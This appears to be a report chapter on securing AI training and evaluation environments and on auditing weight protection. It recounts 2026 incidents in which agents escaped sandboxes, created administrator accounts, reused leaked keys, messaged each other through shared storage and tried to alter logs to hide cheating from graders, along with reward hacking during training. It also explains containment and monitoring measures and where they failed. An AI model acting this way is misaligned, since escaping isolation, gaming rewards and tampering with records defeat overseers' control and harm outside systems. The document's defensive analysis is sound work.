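**Release.** For two weeks, the plant runs the old and new versions side by side, and an inspector examines every weld on which they disagree. The plant then switches to the new version and has inspectors check a larger sample of unmarked images for the first month. The old version stays on the approved list during that month so the plant can switch back within minutes if inspectors find missed cracks.

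## Limiting AI agents that work inside the environment

In the weld example, people wrote the run request, checked it and installed the result. At large AI companies, software now does much of this kind of work. An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands and start jobs. It may take hundreds of steps before a person looks at what it has done.

According to Anthropic's own counts in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Agents at Anthropic also work on live machines. When a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and it found the cause in about two hours. An agent with that kind of access might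 also be able to stop or alter a training run, so the controls on data, settings and weights have to apply to agents as well as people.

### Why access rules for people need revision

Rules for staff assume that each person has one account, works at a limited speed and usually asks a colleague when a task turns out to be impossible. These assumptions can fail for an agent, which can run as a thousand copies sharing one password and may keep trying for hours. An agent's permissions should also be based on the least trustworthy text it reads, such as a web page or an error log, because that text can change what the agent does.

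Human review also becomes harder to sustain. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so reviewing it with the same care would take about eight times as long. Anthropic has Claude check every proposed change before it merges, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. These checks help, but by that estimate they would have missed most of the bugs, and a reviewer built on the same model as the code's author may have the same blind spots.

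An agent can cause problems even when staff use it for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused employees' access, then restored limited access and monitored whole sequences of the model's actions.

### Three failures of isolation in 2026

Developers test a model's hacking skills with some of its safeguards switched off, so they run the tests in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. They also use sandboxes for training that involves tools. In 2026, agents in three supposedly closed environments reached systems outside them.

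OpenAI meant to keep the agents in its cybersecurity evaluations off the internet, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI has since restricted outbound connections, moved risky code into stronger sandboxes and extended its monitoring.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems from an outside partner's test environment that mistakenly had internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company now asks partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen.

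On 20 September, an OpenAI research model reached a public chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to have no live internet access. OpenAI paused its frontier training, added blocks at two independent layers and resumed on 1 October.

The agents left these environments while trying to complete their assigned tasks. No outsider had attacked the environments, and no employee had told the agents to leave. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident on 4 August, but it had deliberately given the model internet access, so this was not a failure of isolation.

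### A separate identity for each agent

Before the July incident, many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same credential for an internal store of software packages, so agents on unrelated tasks could exchange messages through the store. OpenAI later removed the shared credential. When agents share a credential, access records also don't show which agent did what.

The language-model company should give every agent run its own account, tied to a task, a model version and a responsible employee. An agent that helps an engineer should not use her login, because the records would show only her name and the agent would have every permission she had accumulated.

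Each credential should give access only to what the task requires and expire when the task ends. A password that expires after an hour is useless to an agent that finds it in a shared folder the next day. In one of OpenAI's July runs, agents used keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage.

Expiry does not help if an agent can create new accounts. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. An agent should never have permission to create accounts or issue credentials, and software should regularly check existing accounts against the approved list. Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and its internal services must now verify each other's identity before communicating.

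### Closing the indirect routes to live networks

In July, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach shared services that had one, so the company concluded that it had to control indirect routes as well. A developer checking its own environment should list every service that a run can reach and everything those services can reach.

OpenAI has built what it calls an "offline world" of stored web pages, where models can learn to browse without accessing live sites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three layers around it: sandboxes restrict what the model can do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

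Even this environment is not completely sealed, because staff need some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. OpenAI set teams of its own agents to attack the environment, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost all of these services. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that agents escaped from virtual machines and communicated between tasks that the company had meant to isolate.

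OpenAI says it used the findings to strengthen its defences. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it also says the agents found no route to the internet they could easily exploit while evading its monitors. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* notes that outside evaluators had not verified all the fixes.

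Several layers are much better than one, but large numbers of runs reduce the advantage. Suppose that each of three independent layers fails in 5 per cent of runs. All three then fail together with probability

0.05^3 = 0.0125 per cent

which sounds safe. Over 10,000 runs, however, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − 0.000125)^10,000 ≈ 71 per cent

The real figure could be higher, because agents may share what they find, and one flawed service can undermine several layers at once. Anthropic points out that developers run cybersecurity evaluations many thousands of times.

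Written instructions take little effort to add as a layer of protection. Anthropic recommends phrasing a boundary as an order, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim about the environment. In the incidents it disclosed in July, evaluators had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did, which may have made the model less likely to treat the systems it reached as real. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its public products made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. But instructions only work if the model follows them, so they cannot replace a network block, especially in a test of what the model can do without its safeguards.

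### Human approval, and training that rewards an escape

Agents can propose changes to weights or permissions, but people should approve them, with two-party authorization for the most sensitive. For the language-model company, a workable division would be:

| Action | Who may approve it |
|---|---|
| Writing code in a separate copy | The agent, with a log |
| Running a small experiment on separate machines | The agent, within a fixed budget of machine time |
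| Merging code that runs near the weights | One person, after automatic checks |
| Starting a run whose weights might reach customers | Two people |
| Changing permissions, network rules or monitoring | Two people, with no agent able to apply the change itself |

The weld model can't take actions, but the contractor's engineer may well use a commercial coding agent to write her scripts. She could run the agent on a separate computer that holds no X-ray images, labels or signing keys, then review the scripts before moving them to the training computer. Such agents usually need an internet connection to their supplier, which is another reason to keep them out of the training environment.

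These approvals do not cover the changes an agent can cause to the weights during *reinforcement learning*, the later training based on scores or rewards. If an agent gets a high score by breaking out of its environment, training strengthens whatever led it to do so. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied the answer and received a reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the training runs behind the July incident.

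Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It misbehaved more than the same model had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment shows a tendency but does not measure how often a real break-in would occur.

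A developer should treat an escape during training as possible damage to the model as well as a security breach. Investigators need to find out whether the agent was rewarded for escaping and, if it was, return to an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic went back to an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview in February 2026 after seeing milder signs of cheating, and discarded three days of training. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month, and more than 10 per cent of the tasks turned out to need repairs. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms, so their approval was not always reliable.

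### Logs that agents cannot alter

An agent's account should be able to add to the log but never edit or delete an entry. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or change records of their work to hide cheating from automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors used, which suggests that keeping those logs out of reach worked.

OpenAI's September guidelines recommend write-once storage for agents' transcripts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The logging connection also needs protection, because it leads out of the sandbox. A separate program outside the sandbox could collect the records in a fixed format and send nothing back.

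### A tested way to stop every run

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm well before the break-in at Hugging Face. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and rebuilt it. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the break-in began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

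In September, a monitor flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the automatic stop did not work, as Diario TI reports, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours after that. A better detector would not have fixed the failed stop or the delay in cancelling the run.

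OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the company can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, and that a run stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. Anthropic's monitor blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's approach seems the safer default for isolated runs, because the company loses little by restarting a harmless evaluation.

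OpenAI also replayed the July records through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the system needed to find, and the June alert shows that an early warning is not enough.

To stop a model, staff also have to know where it is running. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the incident by 23 July, then found another checkpoint in use and shut it down on 29 July. The register of weight copies that helps prevent theft would also help staff find running copies.

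### How this compares with the nuclear rule

The NRC's concept of a secure operational environment already covers harm from misbehaving connected systems. The same principle suits AI agents, because a barrier should work however the agent behaves.

The nuclear rule, though, protects the system inside the barrier from equipment outside it. A sandbox has to protect everyone outside it from the agent inside, which is the system likely to misbehave. A plant's data diode, which only lets data flow out, would therefore still let an agent send harmful commands.

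The July agents also fit neither of the NRC's categories, inadvertent events and malicious attacks, well, because they used an attacker's methods although nobody intended a break-in. A test for faulty equipment might flood the barrier with meaningless signals, but an agent can search for the one signal that gets through. A plant that connected an agent to its systems should therefore choose a barrier strong enough to stop an attacker, even if nobody suspects the agent of bad intent.

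### Research speed against the damage so far

The controls and pauses have delayed research and taken up computing and staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company paused reinforcement learning on its next models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored agents, so a company with 5,000 accelerators running agents would need roughly 1,000 more to monitor them. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. It had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in a campaign that began in April.

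The known damage is comparatively limited. At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had to rebuild some of its own systems but reports no effect on its customers' data. Someone who counted only these losses could reasonably conclude that the pauses did more harm than the incidents.

That comparison probably understates the value of the controls. The agents gained administrator-level access to part of a company that distributes models to other developers. In a worse case, an agent with such access could alter files that many developers download. Hugging Face also suffered a breach that OpenAI's controls should have prevented, an example of the outside harm that Nevo expects companies to neglect. Some of the delay came from moving work already under way into safer environments, so a company that builds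 the isolation first should lose less time.

OpenAI says its pause put it at a disadvantage and that it could not tell whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). It has proposed common standards so that more careful companies do not fall behind. Anthropic has separately delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but says the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

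The benefit of complete physical separation is less clear. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts it would justify the expense, because research teams would have to work at data centres around the world. OpenAI could instead block all outbound traffic by default, closely monitor the few connections that remain, and reserve full separation for a model that needs SL5.

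### Testing the isolation before a run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A completed isolation test would be a good start. The following list combines Anthropic's advice to its partners with precautions against the failures described above:

1. List every service the run can reach, directly or through another service, and remove those it does not need.
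2. From inside the sandbox, try every type of outbound connection, and confirm that each attempt fails and raises an alert.
3. Search the sandbox for passwords and keys, including any left by earlier runs. Keep the keys to the model's own interface outside it.
4. Confirm that every task has a solution and that its target is working.
5. Check that the instructions state the permitted targets, actions and network limits.
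6. Ask the model to examine the sandbox's settings for weaknesses, then to try to escape. Do this without internet access, preferably inside a second sandbox, with a person watching and an order to stop and report any success.
7. Try to change a log entry from the agent's account.
8. Trigger a harmless test alert at night and time the response.
9. Stop a trial run both automatically and by hand, then confirm that no process, account or copy of the model is still active.
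10. Have a named person sign the results, and repeat the affected tests after any change to the environment.

The fourth check affects security as well as test quality. The evaluation behind the July incident had 898 tasks, of which 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Removing impossible tasks would take away one reason for agents to look for a way out of the environment.

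Anthropic recommends verifying the sandbox's settings before every evaluation. The escape test in step 6 takes longer, so a developer could run it before a series of evaluations and repeat it for each more capable model, which might escape a sandbox that contained earlier ones.

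## Showing an outsider that the controls work

The person who signs an isolation test usually works for the developer, so the signature alone will not satisfy a regulator, an auditor or a customer such as the plant that buys the weld model. These outsiders have different rights to ask for evidence, and not all of the laws behind those rights cover both theft and tampering.

### Who can demand proof, and of what

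The weld contractor answers mainly to the plant, which can write a right of inspection into the purchase contract. Nuclear guidance already expects that contract to require a secure development environment. The language-model company is subject to several laws.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Theft | Tampering | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | In part | Yes | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
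| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes | In general terms | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers that sign it | Yes | In part | July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes, for weights | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Yes | Probably, for weights | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yes | Yes, for weights | 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

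Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with *systemic risk* and for their physical infrastructure. Systemic risk is a danger that stems from the most capable models and could spread widely enough to affect public safety or society as a whole. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the Article does not define "adequate", though an accompanying recital mentions theft and leaks. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the duty from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information, gaining access to a model or ordering a recall.

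Article 15 applies to high-risk systems and covers data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and attacks on confidentiality. Nolte and colleagues interpret it as not requiring organisational measures for cybersecurity. If they are right, a provider might comply without requiring two people to approve a training run.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set two dates for Article 15. The earlier one is for uses that the Act lists, and the later one is for products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Omnibus also ties the term "safety component" to the purpose that the provider states. If the plant were in the EU, Article 15 would probably apply to a contractor who sold the weld model as a way to find dangerous cracks, but perhaps not to one who sold it only to save inspectors' time. A system already in use on the relevant date stays exempt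 until its design changes significantly, so the contractor would need to find out whether retraining counts as such a change.

The three American laws concern *frontier models*, which California and Illinois define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws also cover developers based outside these states if users there can access their models.

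The language-model company is close to the threshold. A common estimate for training is six calculations per weight for each token of text. For a trillion weights and 20 tokens per weight, that comes to

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

which is just above the limit. But many large models use only some of their weights for each token. If this model used a fifth of them, the total would be 2.4 × 10^25, and the state laws would not apply unless later training made up the difference, since fine-tuning counts too.

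California requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats this wording, which covers both tampering and theft. New York's law probably covers both too, because Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the core requirements of all three laws, including protection for weights, as substantially the same.

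The clause covers "unauthorized modification" of the weights, but it is debatable whether that includes a case where somebody poisons the training data and the company then trains on the data in an approved run. Neither California nor Illinois sets a minimum level of protection or defines "unreleased", although the sensible reading of that word includes a model that customers can use but not download.

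Theft alone does not trigger the duty to report a critical safety incident either. California gives developers 15 days to report unauthorised access to weights and Illinois gives them 72 hours, but both states require this report only if the access results in death or injury. If a thief copied the language model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the company would not have to report the theft under that part of either state's definition.

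### The European Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands the few words in Article 55 into detailed commitments that providers can sign. A signatory defines a *Security Goal*, naming the attackers its protections are meant to stop. These attackers must include insiders and non-state outside groups. The signatory then adopts a list of measures, or alternatives that achieve the same purpose.

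Many of the Code's measures, such as a register of every copy of the weights, resemble RAND's. The Code also includes a review, at least every six months, of which people and programs may access unreleased weights. To counter sabotage, it has signatories check their training data for signs of tampering.

Before a signatory to the Code puts a model on the market, it gives the EU's AI Office a report on its Security Goal, its measures and how they meet the goal. The report is unredacted unless a national security law requires redactions. Signatories generally have to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

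Two provisions make the Code less useful as proof to outsiders. Signatories need independent security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, and a developer may be slow to admit that it is. The Code also exempts a model from all the security commitments if it is less capable than some model whose weights are public. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download something better, but less so for tampering, because a backdoor in a mediocre model can still harm its customers.

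### Developers' own frameworks

California also forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so a developer that lowered its security target and then met the lower one would be complying with the law.

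An assessor should therefore compare the current and previous versions, checking for changes in the model ability that triggers stronger security, the attackers the developer means to stop, the deadline for having the protections in place, and what the developer promises to do if it misses that deadline.

The leading developers' commitments vary in how easy they are to check. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover employees who can obtain access to the weights, which a customer would not guess from the name. Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 is easier to check because RAND has published what that level involves. OpenAI requires staff to pause a run if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. This is the easiest of the three to check, since an assessor can trigger an alert and time the response.

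METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published framework wording with notes on which passages come from the European Code and which from California's law. A company that has to write a framework for several jurisdictions can borrow from this wording.

### Turning a claim into a test

The assessor's basic procedure is to write down a claim, the evidence for it, and a test that could prove it false. The claim needs to be specific enough to fail a test, such as "No single employee can copy the weights of the served model" rather than "Our weights are well protected." The evidence for that claim would be the permission settings and the log of approvals. To test it, the assessor could take over an ordinary engineer's account and try to copy a decoy file that has the same protections as the weights.

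The assessor should choose the samples and collect the data herself. A developer that picks its own examples will probably pick tidy ones.

### Tracing training runs to their inputs

Suppose the language-model company started 200 protected runs last year, and the assessor traces 30 of them, chosen at random, to their data, code, settings and approvals. If one of the 200 was improper, the chance that her sample includes it is 30 ÷ 200, or 15 per cent. If ten were improper, the chance of finding at least one is

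1 − (170/200 × 169/199 × … × 161/191) ≈ 81 per cent

A random sample of runs is likely to reveal careless habits but will probably miss a single act of sabotage. The assessor can improve the odds of finding sabotage by adding suspicious runs, such as those whose settings somebody changed at night or those that used data of unknown origin.

An outside reviewer needs to trace the records in both directions. She can start from the list of approved runs to check whether their records are complete, but an unapproved run would not be on that list. To find one, she can start from a model in use or from the machine-time logs and look for a matching approval.

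She can't learn from either direction whether the inputs were sound. For the weld model, she can repeat the blind check on a sample of the labels. For the language model, she can only check that the company screens its data and see whether the screening catches examples she plants in a test copy.

### Comparing deployed files with approved ones

Hashing 2 terabytes takes about 17 minutes at 2 gigabytes per second, so the assessor can check every storage site and a random selection of servers. She should use her own program, because an intruder who controls a server could also alter the program that reports the server's hashes.

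The served model is usually a converted copy of the checkpoint that training produced, so the two have different hashes. The company may have a signed record linking them. If not, the outsider can repeat the conversion and compare the result with the served model, provided the conversion software gives the same output every time.

A server could still keep the approved file on its disk and run a different one from memory. Sending the same questions to the live service and to a reference copy would catch a crude substitution, but probably not a backdoor. The assessor also has to compare the system prompt, the adapters and the other configuration items.

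### Finding out who can read the weights

A company's list of authorised staff is only a starting point for counting who can reach a model's weights. Suppose the list names a group of 40 researchers, but six administrators outside the group can add anyone to it, including themselves. At least 46 people can then reach the weights. The number grows if other staff manage the backups, or if a hosting partner's technicians can open the servers. A full count also includes programs and AI agents with their own accounts.

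To find out how many people actually have access, the assessor should read the permission settings directly from the machines and compare them with the current staff list. Assessors often find accounts that belong to people who have left. She can then pick a few accounts that should have no access and try to open a decoy file with each.

This review shows permissions on only one day. An employee who had access for an hour last month will appear only in the log of permission changes, so the reviewer needs that log too. The review also misses intruders who get around the permissions through a software flaw, and it cannot show whether two authorised people would conspire. The European Code includes periodic "personnel integrity testing", which may help a little with the last problem. A tester could, for example, ask an employee to approve a request without the required reason and see whether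 they refuse.

### Commissioning an attack

In an attack exercise, or *red-teaming*, the company hires specialists to attack it. One goal should be to show whether the weights could be stolen without causing damage, for example by copying a decoy of the same size out of the network. A second should be to test for tampering, for example by changing a reward definition in a copy of the training environment. The company should let the team start from several positions, including those of an outsider, an ordinary engineer and an AI agent, because an exercise that starts only from the internet doesn't test the controls against insiders.

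A successful test attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less. An exercise in which four people work for three weeks takes 12 person-weeks. RAND's SL3 attacker is a group of ten professionals with several months, or about 170 person-weeks if they have four months. The exercise would use about 7 per cent of that effort.

Repeating the exercise helps slowly. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that three independent attempts all fail is

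(1 − *p*)^3

Even if each attack has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding, three independent attacks will all fail about 5 per cent of the time. Three failed attacks therefore do not rule out that a similar team would break into the system more often than not. The written account of how far the attackers got, and how soon anyone noticed, is usually more useful than the final result.

### Testing the stop and the rollback

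The assessor should ask the company to stop the model at a time the staff on duty do not expect, on a part of the service the company can do without for an hour. She measures how long the stop takes, then checks whether any copy is still running. The automatic and manual stops need separate tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's automatic stop failed even though its monitor worked.

To show that rollback works, the company restores an earlier approved version from its backup. The assessor then checks the hash and reruns a sample of the approval tests, including some with customers' adapters.

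A drill can fail to show how long staff would hesitate in a real emergency. Staff who stop a small test region in two minutes may wait an hour before they cut off every paying customer. The assessor can at least find out who has the authority to cut customers off overnight, and whether that person knows they have it.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

The public still knows little about how leading developers perform in tests like these. The outside review of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections covered an early design, so it does not measure how well the finished controls work.

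Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to mandate outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

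The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the methods and any conflicts of interest. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

It is uncertain how much the audit will reveal about security. The auditor checks compliance with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, which includes the developer's duty to follow its own framework. A developer whose framework requires little can therefore get a clean report with modest protections. The law requires auditors to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but it does not mention computer security expertise or require an attack exercise, so an auditor could satisfy the law largely by reading documents.

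The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want the job again next year. A federal discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act" would partly address this by having the government license and oversee auditing bodies, according to DLA Piper (2026), which also reports that Virginia has told state officials to study whether a similar scheme is feasible. Licensing would make it easier to exclude lenient auditors, but it would not by itself change who pays them.

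### Publishing evidence without helping attackers

A detailed audit report is useful to someone trying to steal a model, because it may show which storage system has the weakest protection, how much data can leave before triggering an alert, and which staff have access. But an outsider who sees none of these details has to trust the developer's claim that the controls work.

Some security engineers argue for publishing nearly everything about a control except the secret keys, on the old principle that a good control should work even if an attacker knows its design. This is a sound reason to publish the general design of two-party authorization or remote attestation. It applies less well to monitoring, which often depends on the attacker not knowing which transfers will attract attention, and not at all to weaknesses that the developer has found but not yet fixed.

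Illinois lets the developer require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbid her to copy them or take notes away. These restrictions protect the developer's secrets, which could otherwise be stolen from the auditor's laptop. But strict limits on notes could make it hard for her to support her findings later, so the developer should at least keep a sealed copy of her working papers.

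Developers mainly use redaction to keep sensitive details from outside readers. In California and Illinois, a developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Illinois requires the developer to keep audit reports longer, for as long as it deploys a frontier model plus five years.

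The developer makes the redactions, so it could remove an embarrassing failure by calling it a security matter. Under the Illinois law, even the state agency and the attorney general are entitled only to a redacted audit report. The EU's arrangement is stronger in this respect, since the AI Office receives the full Model Report under a duty of confidentiality. But it also creates a new target for attackers, because one office will hold detailed descriptions of how several leading developers protect their models.

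Two additions would make redacted reports more credible with little extra work. The auditor could sign a statement that the redactions do not change the overall conclusion, and the developer could publish a hash of the full report on the day the report arrives. The hash would not reveal the contents, but a court or regulator that later obtained the report could use it to check whether anyone had altered the text. For an unfixed weakness, the developer could withhold the details until a set date and then publish them once the repair has passed a second test.

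### A sample assessment

Suppose the language-model company claims SL3 protection against theft and tampering, and hires an outside team to check. The team grades a finding "severe" if one person could steal or alter the model unnoticed, "moderate" if a control exists but fails in some conditions, and "minor" if a record is wrong but protection is unaffected. The company has 30 days to fix a severe finding and 90 days to fix a moderate one.

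| Claim | Test | Finding | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every protected run has a complete record | Traced 30 of 200 runs | Two records omit the version of the script that filtered web text | Moderate |
| Servers run only the approved version | Compared hashes and system prompts on 400 servers | All the weights match, but 12 servers use an old system prompt | Moderate |
| No single person can copy the weights | Compared permissions with the approved list of 38 people | Three backup administrators can each decrypt a full copy alone | Severe |
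| Criminals cannot copy the weights from outside | Four attackers spent three weeks trying to copy a decoy | They reached an office network but not the protected one | None |
| Nobody can steer training unnoticed | A tester posed as a paid rater and rewarded wrong answers | The ratings reached the next training set, in a test copy, without an alert | Severe |
| Staff can stop the model at any hour | Unannounced drill at 3 a.m. in one region | Automatic stop took 40 seconds; manual stop took 55 minutes because the manager on call lacked authority | Moderate |
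| The previous version is ready for use | Restored it from backup | It passed after five hours, but the register lists the wrong storage site | Minor |

The team concludes that the claim fails for insiders, whom SL3 is supposed to cover. For outside criminals, the failed attack only weakly supports the claim, because a real group would have had more time. The team did not test whether the model already contains a backdoor, and says so on the first page of its report so that nobody takes the clean server check as evidence that the model has none.

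The company can fix the backup problem within days by splitting the decryption key between two departments. The rating problem will take longer to fix. The company could have several raters score the same answers and investigate anyone who regularly disagrees with the rest, although a group of raters working together might still escape detection.

The published version lists the claims, the grades and the deadlines. It reports severe weaknesses in staff access and in the collection of ratings, but leaves out the backups and the rater's method until the team has tested the repairs. This lets customers see that the company does not yet meet SL3 without telling a thief much about where to start.
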